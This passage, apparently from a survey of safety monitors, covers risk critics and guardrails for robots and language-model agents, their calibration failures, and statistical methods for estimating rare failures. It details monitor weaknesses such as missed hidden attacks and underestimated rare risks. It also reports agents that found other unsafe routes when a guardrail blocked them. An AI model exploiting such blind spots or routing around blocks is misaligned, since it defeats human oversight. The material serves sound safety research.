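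Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a specified treatment. Ideally, such models learn from randomised trials, because learning from ordinary records requires strong assumptions about why some patients got the treatment and others didn't. Estimating the risk without intervention is easier for an overseer of software agents, who can let a random sample of stopped episodes continue in a sandbox. The estimate is valid as long as the sandbox behaves like the real system.

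According to both medical papers, a randomised comparison is the best test of whether using a model helps. Some hospitals or teams get the model, others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Such a trial measures the effect of the whole system and doesn't depend on the model's calibration. For rare catastrophes, though, it would need very many episodes in each group.

### Predictors that rely on forecasts

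Calibration can also fail when a robot's safety predictor uses a world model, a neural network that forecasts what the robot will see next. Robotics researchers have measured how the safety estimates get worse as the forecasts do.

Mao and colleagues tested safety predictors on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small real car. Each predictor used recent camera images to estimate the probability that the system would be safe a given number of frames later. Some estimated this probability directly. Others first forecast future images, or compressed versions of them, and then judged whether the forecast was safe. All learned from labelled outcomes, without bootstrapping.

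The judging step was very accurate on real images but much less accurate on distorted forecasts. For the racing car, it classified 0.4% of unsafe real images as safe, but 53% of unsafe images in a test set of strongly distorted forecasts. For the small real car, the rates were 2.7% and 18%. These errors make the estimated risk too low.

One remedy adapts the judging network to each forecast without new labels. It makes several altered copies of the forecast image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusts the network so that its answers for the copies become more consistent and confident. This reduced the error rate on distorted forecasts from 53% to 7% for the racing car, but only from 22% to 17% for the cart. The procedure has no information about which answer is right, so it could also make the network more confident in a consistent mistake.

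Calibration often got worse as the prediction horizon lengthened. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across groups of cases. Each cell shows the error before and after a correction fitted to separate data. The three horizons were 10, 20 and 30 frames for the cart and 30, 60 and 90 frames for the car.

| Predictor | Short horizon | Middle horizon | Long horizon |
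| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart, direct | 0.135 → 0.003 | 0.403 → 0.003 | 0.739 → 0.006 |
| Real car, direct | 0.066 → 0.029 | 0.181 → 0.061 | 0.280 → 0.075 |
| Real car, one of four world models | 0.066 → 0.004 | 0.123 → 0.074 | 0.221 → 0.146 |

One world-model predictor for the racing car was an exception to this pattern, with an error of about 0.005 or less at all three horizons even before correction. The correction worked less well on the real car than in the simulations. The researchers divided each system's data at random into training, correction and test sets, so these results include no drift between correction and testing.

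Whether world models help at long horizons depends on their quality. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found that accuracy fell faster with world models than with direct prediction. The 2025 paper reports the opposite, but at the racing car's longest horizon only the newest of four world models beat the best direct predictor.

A bootstrapped critic can inherit the same kind of error. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a margin critic entirely on a world model's forecasts, using the discounted margin equation described earlier. In one example, the training data showed no car entering a certain danger zone. When a simulated car drove towards it, the world model forecast that the car would suddenly appear somewhere safe. The critic learned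 from this forecast that driving into the zone was harmless.

One remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. The method trains several networks to forecast the next state and measures how much their forecasts disagree, after removing the part due to ordinary randomness. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the state counts as a failure in the margin equation, so the critic also learns to avoid the states that lead to it.

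In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one. Without a filter, the arm failed in 41% of trials. A filter based on the ordinary margin critic reduced this to 30%, and the new filter reduced it to 20%. The new filter also overrode the arm's actions about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary one, and left more tasks unfinished.

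### Conformal bounds and the assumption behind them

The threshold in this method comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose we know the size of a critic's errors in 99 test cases and sort them from smallest to largest. If the next case is just like the others, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest. In general, with M past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the bound is the error at position (M + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

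The calculation requires no assumptions about how the critic works, but it does require the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases, with the new case included, is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source meet this condition.

A bound calculated from a critic's past errors becomes unreliable when the distribution of those errors drifts. Suppose the errors were spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so that a bound of 0.095 covered 95% of cases. If an update to the agent spreads them evenly between 0 and 0.2, the same bound covers only 47.5%, and nothing in the original calculation shows the drop. Interventions also make the bound unreliable, because the cases with known outcomes are then mostly those in which the overseer saw no need to act.

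Consecutive steps of one episode are not exchangeable either, since each depends on those before it. Seo and colleagues therefore calculate one number per episode, a high quantile of the disagreement among the networks, and apply conformal prediction to whole episodes to set a threshold. In a new episode like the old ones, the disagreement will then stay below the threshold at most steps, with a probability they choose. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that the filter will recognise unfamiliar ones. In a simulated driving test, the critic recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when the threshold was raised by 0.3.

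Mao and colleagues used conformal prediction to put error bars on their corrected probabilities. They grouped the predictions into bins, drew repeated samples from each bin, and compared the average prediction in each sample with the observed frequency of safety. With a target of 95%, the bounds covered between 96% and 99% of errors on the three systems. The bounds averaged 4 percentage points for the cart, 6 for the real car and 9 for the racing car. Such error bars are useful when the risk is 30%, but not when an overseer needs to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. They also apply to the average over a bin, so an unfamiliar state gets the same error bar as the familiar states in its bin.

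It is efficient to test a critic where it is most likely to be wrong, update it and then choose the next case, but cases chosen this way are no longer exchangeable. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a way to keep a guarantee despite this. They studied a drone that has to overtake another drone and fly through a gate. A learned value function predicts the states from which the drone can do this safely, and the method simulates flights from states near the predicted boundary to test them.

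The guarantee uses a theorem about data compression that bounds the final model's error based on how many of the chosen cases were enough to determine that model. The theorem requires always choosing the case with the largest error, but a case's error is unknown until it is tested. The researchers therefore estimate the errors, then use conformal prediction on a separate set of independently drawn cases to make it likely that the estimates are high enough. In simulations that varied two to four of the twelve state dimensions, the resulting bounds on the share of misclassified states were between about 1% and 2%. The comparison leaves out the runs that did not finish within the limit of 70 rounds.

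The bound applies to states drawn evenly from the chosen region. An agent that picks actions with low estimated risk doesn't visit states evenly, and it may spend much of its time in the 1% or 2% that the model gets wrong.

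## Risk critics for language-model agents

The Bellman equation requires the state to contain everything relevant about the past, a requirement called the Markov assumption. Even a full transcript may violate it, because the transcript omits events the agent has not observed, such as a colleague deleting the backup. Practical systems also compress the transcript to pool similar runs, and the compression can discard relevant information.

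### How a text history becomes a state

Suppose half of an agent's runs read a file of passwords and half don't, and all of them later draft an email. Of the runs that read the file, 20% leak a password, and the others never do. A monitor has separate states for having just read the file and having just skipped it, but only one state for drafting, from which 10% of all runs leak. Solving the Bellman equation passes this 10% back to both earlier states, where the true risks are 20% and 0%. More data won't correct the error. A Monte Carlo estimate for runs that have just read the file would be right, because it averages the outcomes of those runs only.

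Existing systems compress the history in very different ways. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reduces it to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions that an expert has chosen. (The ProbGuard described earlier, which samples completions of a response, is a different system.) *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It sorts the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels, from safe to violated.

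Other systems compress the history with neural networks. *DreamGuard* updates a fixed-length vector after every step, and training determines what the vector retains. ReGuard, from *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), uses a small language model fine-tuned to read a text description of the situation. BRT-Align, from *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025), monitors single responses instead of an agent's actions. It takes the language model's internal representation of the latest token as the state. Karnik and Bansal note that the exact state would be the model's stored data on all earlier tokens, which grows with the text and is impractical to analyse.

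| System | Training signal | Output | Does it bootstrap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ProbGuard* | Counts of moves between states | Probability of staying safe | Yes |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | Counts of moves between risk levels | Probability of a violation within a few steps | Yes |
| Pandya and colleagues, ReGuard | Distance to failure in a simulator | Margin | Yes |
| Karnik and Bansal, first variant | Offensiveness of the text after each token | Margin | Yes |
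| Karnik and Bansal, second variant | Offensiveness of the finished text | Margin | No |
| *DreamGuard* | Labels for hazardous steps | Risk score between 0 and 1 | No |

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran a statistical test of the Markov assumption on their own data, and it was clearly rejected. The current state predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, the last two states 81.6% and the last three 83.6%. They still kept the model that uses only the current state, because a monitor using the last two states raised alarms at exactly the same rates on their 72 test runs. Alarm rates depend only on which runs cross a threshold, so this match doesn't show that the simpler model's probabilities are right.

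### Counting moves between states

In *ProbGuard*'s main example, a household agent puts water on the stove, and then its owner asks it to fetch a package from the porch. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long.

ProbGuard estimates the transition probabilities from recorded runs. In 31 of 184 cases with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, the stove was on in the next state, which gives a probability of about 17%. A model checker then solves for the probability of never reaching the forbidden combination. If that probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, ProbGuard either adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the agent. This is bootstrapping in the same sense as least-squares TD, although it involves no neural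 network.

An agent that has been away for nine minutes has much less time to return than an agent that has been away for one minute, but these three questions don't distinguish them, so both get the same estimate. For traffic rules with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, which removes this problem but greatly increases the number of states.

The researchers recorded 30 runs for each task or driving scenario. Their theory requires 530 to 100,000 runs for the household tasks and 185 to 1,016 for driving to estimate the probability to within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. They say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify it. Even with enough runs, their guarantee would cover only sampling error, not errors caused by a poor choice of states.

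The driving figures come from a weaker guarantee because the stronger one would have required too many observations. The number required rises with the square of an amplification factor, which measures how much an error in one transition probability can grow in the final answer. This factor was between 1 and 481 for the household tasks, but between ten million and a hundred million for driving. The driving software, which uses neural networks and hand-written rules but no language model, stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of its control cycles.

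Part of the difficulty comes from how ProbGuard treats moves it has never observed. For the household tasks, it adds one imaginary observation of every move that the expert's rules permit, so that none counts as impossible. In driving, this can badly distort the results. Suppose a car spends 10,000 cycles in a state and leaves it only ten times, five times to each of two safe states. Adding one imaginary observation to each exit, including an exit into a collision that never happened, makes collisions account for one exit in thirteen. The researchers therefore used raw counts for driving, which avoid inventing dangerous moves but treat real ones as impossible if they haven't been observed.

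Neither approach can measure the chance of a rare failure. Suppose an agent has been in a state 200 times without failing, the rules permit four next states including failure, and the true chance of failing is 0.0001. Raw counts give an estimate of zero. Adding the imaginary observations, one for each possible next state, gives 1/204, which is about fifty times too high. Both estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, but so is an estimate of 10%. Even with all the runs the theory requires, a guarantee of accuracy to within 0.1 would not be useful for a risk this small.

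ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven driving scenarios, but its false-alarm rate depended heavily on the threshold. When it raised an alarm only if the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.3, it raised none on safe runs. The false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. Warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead at 0.3, while the earliest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, came at 0.7. The ProbGuard paper describes the risk estimates as well calibrated but doesn't compare them with how often collisions occurred.

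The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows the trade between safety and completed tasks.

| Intervention | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
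| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the agent completed about 1.3 fewer tasks for each unsafe run prevented by stopping it. When it was warned instead, it completed only about 0.4 fewer, because it could often find a safer way to continue, but more unsafe runs remained.

### A chain with no safe ending

Dhodapkar and Pishori also count moves between states, using 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated office and programming tasks. In their chain, only a violation ends an episode, and every state can eventually lead to one, so the chain gives a failure probability of 1 from every state. But actual runs can also end safely. They averaged 8.3 steps, and only 2 of 67 debugging runs ended in a violation.

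The researchers therefore compute the chance of a violation within the next five steps. This avoids an uninformative estimate of 1, but the estimate can still be too high near the end of a task, because the chain includes steps the agent will never take.

Leaving the type of task out of the state also put the risk levels in the wrong order. In a single chain for all tasks, the "mild" risk level had a 46.3% chance of leading to a violation within five steps, and the "critical" level only 29.5%. Mild states occurred mostly in communication tasks, all of which ended in violations. With a separate chain for each type of task, higher risk levels had higher probabilities of violation.

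The resulting monitor detected 94.7% of the violations in the test runs, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. A language model that judged one step at a time detected 52.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 38.2%. But the type of task predicts most of the outcomes. All 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs ended in violations, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that raised an alarm on every communication and data-handling task would catch 97% of the violations in the full data set and falsely flag 12% of the safe runs. The test is therefore weak evidence that the chain's step-by-step probabilities add anything.

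The definition of a violation also limits the result. The labels depend mainly on which tools and files the agent uses and don't account for what an email says, so an agent that removed all personal details before sending a summary could still get a violation label.

### Training networks on distance or on outcomes

ReGuard estimates a margin with the discounted equation described earlier and double Q-learning. In its main test, a simulated car has to pass two obstacles without leaving the road. At each step the language model reads the car's position, its heading and the distances to the obstacles, then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The simulator supplies the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The car also has to reach a goal, so the equation includes the distance to the goal.

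The estimate assumes that ReGuard's fallback policy takes over after the proposed action, whereas the failure probability u assumes that the agent continues as usual. An action can therefore be dangerous if a careless agent continues after it, yet count as safe under this estimate because the fallback policy could recover from it.

Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a "privileged" version that received the exact state of the simulation instead of text. Driving on its own, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. The privileged version succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. Some starting positions may have made failure unavoidable, so the gap between the two versions is a better measure of how much relying on text hurts performance than ReGuard's failure rate alone.

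As a monitor, ReGuard accepted 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but rejected only 56% of those from which the policy couldn't. The researchers conclude that the critic overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover, and so underestimates the risk. Choosing the actions with the best estimates could cause this, as explained earlier, and so could the discount, but the researchers didn't test which was responsible.

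Even so, the critic was useful when it took over driving from other language models, raising their success rates more than a monitor trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash did. That monitor could stop the simulation just before a crash, which isn't possible for a moving car. Pairing the monitor with a good fallback policy hardly helped, because its warnings came too late for any steering to prevent a crash.

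In a smaller test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o without special training. All of these tests had a simulator that measured the distance to failure exactly. Pandya and colleagues say that many kinds of agent still lack reliable simulators.

Karnik and Bansal compared bootstrapping with learning from outcomes more directly in their work on BRT-Align, by training both kinds of critic on the same responses. Failure means offensive text, as measured by a classifier trained on tweets. One critic bootstraps from token to token, while the other learns to predict the classifier's score for the finished response. The table shows both critics' results for Llama 2 7B, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

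| Critic | Unsafe responses recognised | Safe responses recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrapped | 98.5% ± 0.7 | 75.0% ± 5.8 |
| Trained on the finished response | 96.0% ± 0.4 | 84.0% ± 0.9 |

The bootstrapped critic raised more false alarms than the other critic, and its results varied more between training runs, but it warned earlier for all five language models tested. For one of them, gpt-oss-20b, its first correct warning came after about 12 tokens on average, compared with 29 for the other critic. A critic that raises alarms more readily will tend to raise them earlier, so part of this lead may reflect the false alarms.

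The bootstrapped critic estimates the worst score at any point in the response, while the other critic estimates the final score. The test used the final score as the correct answer, which favours the second critic, so the results don't show that bootstrapping itself made the estimates worse. Small errors can also add up over the many tokens of a long response.

*DreamGuard* computes its training labels from the distance to a hazard, without bootstrapping. The label is 1 for a hazardous step and the step just before it, shrinks exponentially for earlier steps up to a fixed distance, and is 0 for all other steps. This is similar to a discounted Monte Carlo target, and the output is a score for how near a hazard seems, not the probability that one will occur. DreamGuard combines this score with another for immediate hazards and stops the agent if either the immediate-hazard score or the combined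 score is too high.

On a test of security risks such as data leaks and credential abuse, the full system detected 77.2% of unsafe runs and falsely flagged 9.8% of safe ones. Without the recurrent network, which provided memory of earlier steps, it flagged every unsafe run but also 73.7% of the safe ones.

DreamGuard set its thresholds by applying conformal prediction to safe runs from Dhodapkar and Pishori's tasks. On other runs of those tasks, it detected 96.3% of the unsafe ones and falsely flagged 3.7% of the safe ones. With the same thresholds, the false-alarm rate rose to 29.4% on a test of attacks hidden in web pages and emails. The conformal guarantee no longer applied because these runs differed from the calibration runs. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

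### Asking a language model to predict the consequences

Another approach is to have a language model predict an action's consequences. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, and checks the predicted consequences against a written safety policy. It reports safety rates above 97.6% on two sets of tasks. In DreamGuard's tests, however, SafePred detected only 37% of the unsafe runs on Dhodapkar and Pishori's tasks and falsely flagged 44% of the safe ones. Its success evidently depends on the type of agent and task.

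*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why such systems give inconsistent results. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested four language models on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. The agents worked without predictions, with predictions as optional advice, or with a guardrail that blocked actions when it predicted a violation.

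On the office tasks, blocking raised the score for following safety rules for all four models, for example from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens, and two of the models completed clearly fewer tasks. Advice alone lowered the safety score of two models. On the household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed safely from 20% to 33%, but lowered it for the other three models.

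The predictions were often poor. Some models missed many of the risky steps but still had good overall accuracy because most steps were harmless. If violations are rare, a predictor that always answers "safe" is also very accurate. Accuracy on risks also fell for events further ahead.

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the predictions, and some of the safety gains remained, so part of the benefit must come from something other than the content of the predictions, perhaps from making the agent reconsider its action. Safer behavior in tests of a risk critic therefore doesn't show that its estimates are accurate. Agents can also commit violations when the predictions are correct, as they did even after a sandbox had confirmed the predictions for individual actions.

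### Blocking actions on an estimated probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a possible guardrail that would calculate an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action will cause a specified harm, and block the action if the bound is too high. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One of its uses would be as a guardrail of this kind.

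The bound allows for more than one explanation of the evidence. Suppose an agent is about to run an unfamiliar script, and three explanations of what it does have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The chances of losing records under them are 0%, 0.1% and 50% respectively, so the average risk is about 0.5%. A more cautious guardrail uses the risk under the most dangerous explanation that is still plausible. If an explanation needs a probability of at least 1% to count as plausible, the bound is 50% and the guardrail blocks the script. If the threshold is 5%, the bound is 0.1%.

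This approach is attractive for predicting harm that has never occurred. Even if the logs contain no example of the final step that causes a failure, a system trained on how databases work could infer that a script will destroy records. Considering several explanations also preserves uncertainty that is lost in a single estimate.

The mathematical results assume that one can calculate the probabilities of the competing explanations, which is not feasible for a realistic set of explanations about the world. A neural network could approximate these probabilities, but its errors would then affect the bound. The results also assume that the true explanation is among those considered. Bengio and colleagues present the work as theory and leave building a practical guardrail as an open problem.

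A risk critic also needs a definition of harm, which is difficult to write. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and enforce safe behaviour. In one test, language models translating ordinary language into a formal planning language preserved the meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. A guardrail that reads ordinary language could avoid this translation, but it would still have to interpret vague words such as "harm" correctly.

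A guardrail that judges actions one at a time can let small risks add up. If it allows every action with a harm probability below 0.1%, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions just below that threshold has a 63% chance of causing harm. Limiting the total risk of a run would avoid this, but it requires forecasting everything the agent will do next. Agents may also try to get around a block. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

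Blocking an action can also be dangerous. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed. Stopping is usually safer for an agent that edits files, but not always. A guardrail should therefore estimate both the risk of an action and the risk of stopping, and compare them.

### Harm much rarer than in the tests

Failures were common in most of these tests. Without a monitor, ProbGuard's household agent was unsafe in 41% of runs, and 52% of Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs ended in violations. The lowest failure rate was in one of Karnik and Bansal's data sets, where gpt-oss-20b gave offensive responses to 0.4% of the prompts, which is still forty times the rate of a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

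Detection rates from such tests can mislead about how a monitor would perform when failures are rare. In its best results, DreamGuard detected 96.3% of unsafe runs and falsely flagged 3.7% of safe ones. If it kept those rates when one run in 10,000 was unsafe, it would raise about 380 false alarms for each real one. With the 29.4% false-alarm rate from the test of hidden attacks, it would raise thousands for each real one.

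Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but setting it reliably takes a lot of data. Conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 safe runs for calibration to limit false alarms to one safe run in 10,000. Collecting that many may be practical for a widely used agent, but measuring how many unsafe runs the stricter threshold misses requires examples of the rare failure, which safe runs don't provide.

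The tests also don't show whether a stated risk of one in 10,000 is correct. ReGuard and BRT-Align produce margins, and DreamGuard produces a score. ProbGuard and the monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori produce probabilities, but their tests measure alarms and warning times, not whether runs with a given estimated risk fail at that rate. A monitor could detect nearly all the common violations in these tests and still give a rare catastrophe a probability of zero.

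## Checking the estimate with methods that do not bootstrap

The direct way to check a stated failure probability is to run the agent and count failures. If n independent episodes produce no failures, the true probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An agent that fails with probability p per episode completes all n without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about three million.

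An agent whose risk is right at the level the test is meant to establish will usually fail it. With a true risk of exactly 0.0001 per episode, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 episodes without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its risk must be about 0.0000035, almost thirty times lower.

Bootstrapping doesn't reduce the amount of data a direct test needs. Cheng and Weare saved data in training by learning from single transitions, but those transitions give information about a rare failure only through the Bellman equation. A check meant to catch mistakes in solving that equation can't rely on it.

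The test also measures only the average risk over episodes from the usual start. If the critic assigns a risk of 0.0001 to some group of later states, checking that number takes another 30,000 episodes from those states without a catastrophe, and an updated agent needs a new test. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* describes a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of driving without a fault. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash to show that its crash rate is below one per 100 million miles.

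### Testing more often where failures are likely

Importance sampling needs fewer episodes because it tests dangerous cases more often than they normally occur, then corrects for having done so:

1. Choose a sampling distribution q that favours dangerous cases.
2. Draw cases from q and run the agent on each.
3. Give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often case x occurs in normal use.
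4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of episodes.

Suppose one starting situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the agent fails in 10% of dangerous situations and never in others. The true risk is 0.0001. If the tester makes half of the test cases dangerous, each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 episodes about 50 fail, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, with a typical error of 14%. Plain counting would need about 530,000 episodes for the same accuracy.

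Now suppose there is a second kind of dangerous situation, just as common and just as risky, which the tester doesn't know about and draws only once in a million episodes. The true risk is 0.0002, but nearly every test of 1,000 episodes gives about 0.0001, and the usual error bars show nothing wrong. About once in 10,000 such tests, the unknown danger appears and causes a failure. That failure has a weight of 1,000, so the estimate jumps to about 1. The method is unbiased, so its estimates average to the true risk over many tests, but a single test will almost certainly give an estimate that is too low.

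### Borrowing failures from weaker agents

To choose q well, the tester has to know where failures are likely, but a good agent provides few examples. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) by training a network on episodes recorded while the agent was still learning, when it failed more often. The network predicted the chance of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of randomness in the agent's actions. It learned from finished episodes, without bootstrapping.

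The researchers tested this on a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. For the car, the starting condition was the shape of the track, and failure meant hitting a wall. The humanoid had to stay standing. After training on about 300,000 episodes, one typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. The table shows how much testing it took to find a first failure (the median over five agents) and to estimate the risk to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

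| Task | Episodes | Plain testing | Guided testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | To find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Car | To estimate the risk | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | To find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid | To estimate the risk | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure takes much less testing than estimating the risk, because one bad track is enough to show a failure, while estimating the risk requires sampling every kind of failure. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Plain testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version picked using guided testing was more than three times as robust as the one picked using plain testing.

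The method estimates the risk by sampling starting conditions with probability proportional to how common each one is times the square root of its predicted risk. Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter. If every prediction is ten times too low, the factor of ten cancels and the sampling distribution stays the same, so a badly calibrated predictor can still be a very good guide. The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to how earlier agents failed. A weakness that appears only in the final agent would have a low predicted risk and might go untested.

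### Using a risk critic as the guide

A risk critic can guide the sampling of each step as well as the start. At state s, the tester draws the next state s′ in proportion to P(s′ | s) · û(s′), so moves to states with a high estimated risk become more common. To weight an episode, the tester divides the ordinary probability of each move by the probability used in the test, then multiplies these ratios together.

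With a perfect critic, a single episode gives the exact answer. In the database example, the safe endings have a risk of 0, so the test always goes from Routine to Elevated to Exposed to failure. The weight is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, the true risk. With an imperfect critic, the weights vary from episode to episode and the test needs more episodes, but the average stays correct. The critic's errors then cost efficiency without biasing the estimate, provided that:

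- every path that can lead to failure keeps a positive chance of being drawn;
- the tester knows the ordinary probability and the test probability of each altered move;
- the tester fixes the number of episodes in advance, and updates the critic only between batches;
- the agent, its surroundings and the judging of failures are the same in the test as in normal use.

The first condition fails in the case that bootstrapping handles worst. If the critic has no data on what happens in Exposed and gives it an estimate of zero, the test never visits that state, so the check confirms the mistaken estimate.

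A simple safeguard is to run a random tenth of the episodes with ordinary sampling and compute all weights from the combined distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, and even with a useless critic the test needs at most about ten times as many episodes as plain counting. The tester has to choose between ordinary and altered sampling once per episode. If the tester chooses again at every step, every failure can still occur, but the weights can grow with each step.

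Long episodes can make the estimate unreliable even with a good critic. If the ratio at each of 1,000 steps is typically 10% away from 1, with independent deviations, the average squared weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and a few episodes dominate the result. It is better to alter only the few steps that matter.

### Automated vehicles

Traffic suits this method because most driving is uneventful and a crash usually depends on a few seconds. Suppose that in one drive out of 100, the car ahead is so close that if it braked hard, a crash would follow 20% of the time. The driver ahead brakes hard in one of every 10,000 such moments, so the risk of such a crash is 0.0000002 per drive. If the simulator makes the car ahead brake hard in half of these moments, one test drive in 1,000 ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.0002. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 100,000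 of these drives, compared with 500 million in ordinary traffic.

The critic here has to identify dangerous moments and the manoeuvres that could cause a crash. If it also flags harmless moments, the extra changes make the weights more variable. If it overlooks a dangerous one, ordinary traffic still produces that crash at its usual rate, so the estimate remains unbiased, but the crash probably won't occur in a short test.

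Early work on lane changes and car-following used simple hand-built distributions. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes how later methods combined several distributions, each centred on the most likely way to reach one kind of danger, so that every known kind would be sampled. In 2023, Feng and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning, which trains the surrounding traffic only on the moments that matter for safety. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applied this method to generating test environments. According to *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026), such work shows that learning-based methods can actively expose failures, though sparse rewards still often hamper reinforcement learning for driving.

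### Restarting from states nearer to failure

Splitting leaves all the probabilities as they are and changes where episodes begin:

1. Define levels of progress towards failure.
2. Run many episodes from the start, record the share that reach the first level, and save the complete state of each one that does.
3. Restart copies from those saved states and record the share that reach the next level.
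4. Repeat up to failure and multiply the shares.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* notes that the copies need fresh randomness, or they would all repeat the same future. The tester can fix the levels beforehand or set them during the test, usually so that a fixed share of the runs passes each one. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes the second, adaptive version. On the four-step ladder from earlier, 1,000 copies per level would give a typical error of about 19%.

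Splitting resembles bootstrapping because it multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. But it restarts runs from complete states that the agent reached, in the proportions in which it reached them. Each copy continues from its own history, so splitting keeps apart runs that a monitor might confuse, such as those where the agent has read the password file and those where it hasn't.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of splitting to single responses. Suppose a model has begun 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The method sorts the responses into a harmless group of 98 and a dangerous group of two, then draws 50 copies from each. To keep each group's total weight unchanged, it gives each harmless copy a weight of 0.0196 and each dangerous copy a weight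 of 0.0004. The model continues all 100 copies, and the method regroups them at the next checkpoint. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped. The best grouping would use the chance that an unfinished response will end up harmful, which is what a risk critic estimates. The critic can guide the grouping even if its estimates are inaccurate, as long as they separate responses with different chances of ending up harmful.

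Several guides were tested on a small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often one innocent opening leads to a toxic story. Plain sampling of about a million stories produced only 13 toxic ones, which gives a reference probability of 0.0000124 with an uncertainty of about 28%. Each run of the method used 14,336 samples.

| Guide | Average estimate | Runs that estimated zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
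| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random groups | 0.0000214 | 91% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity of the text so far | 0.0000186 | 6% | 0.38 |
| Model's internal activations, then toxicity | 0.0000129 | 3% | 2.16 |

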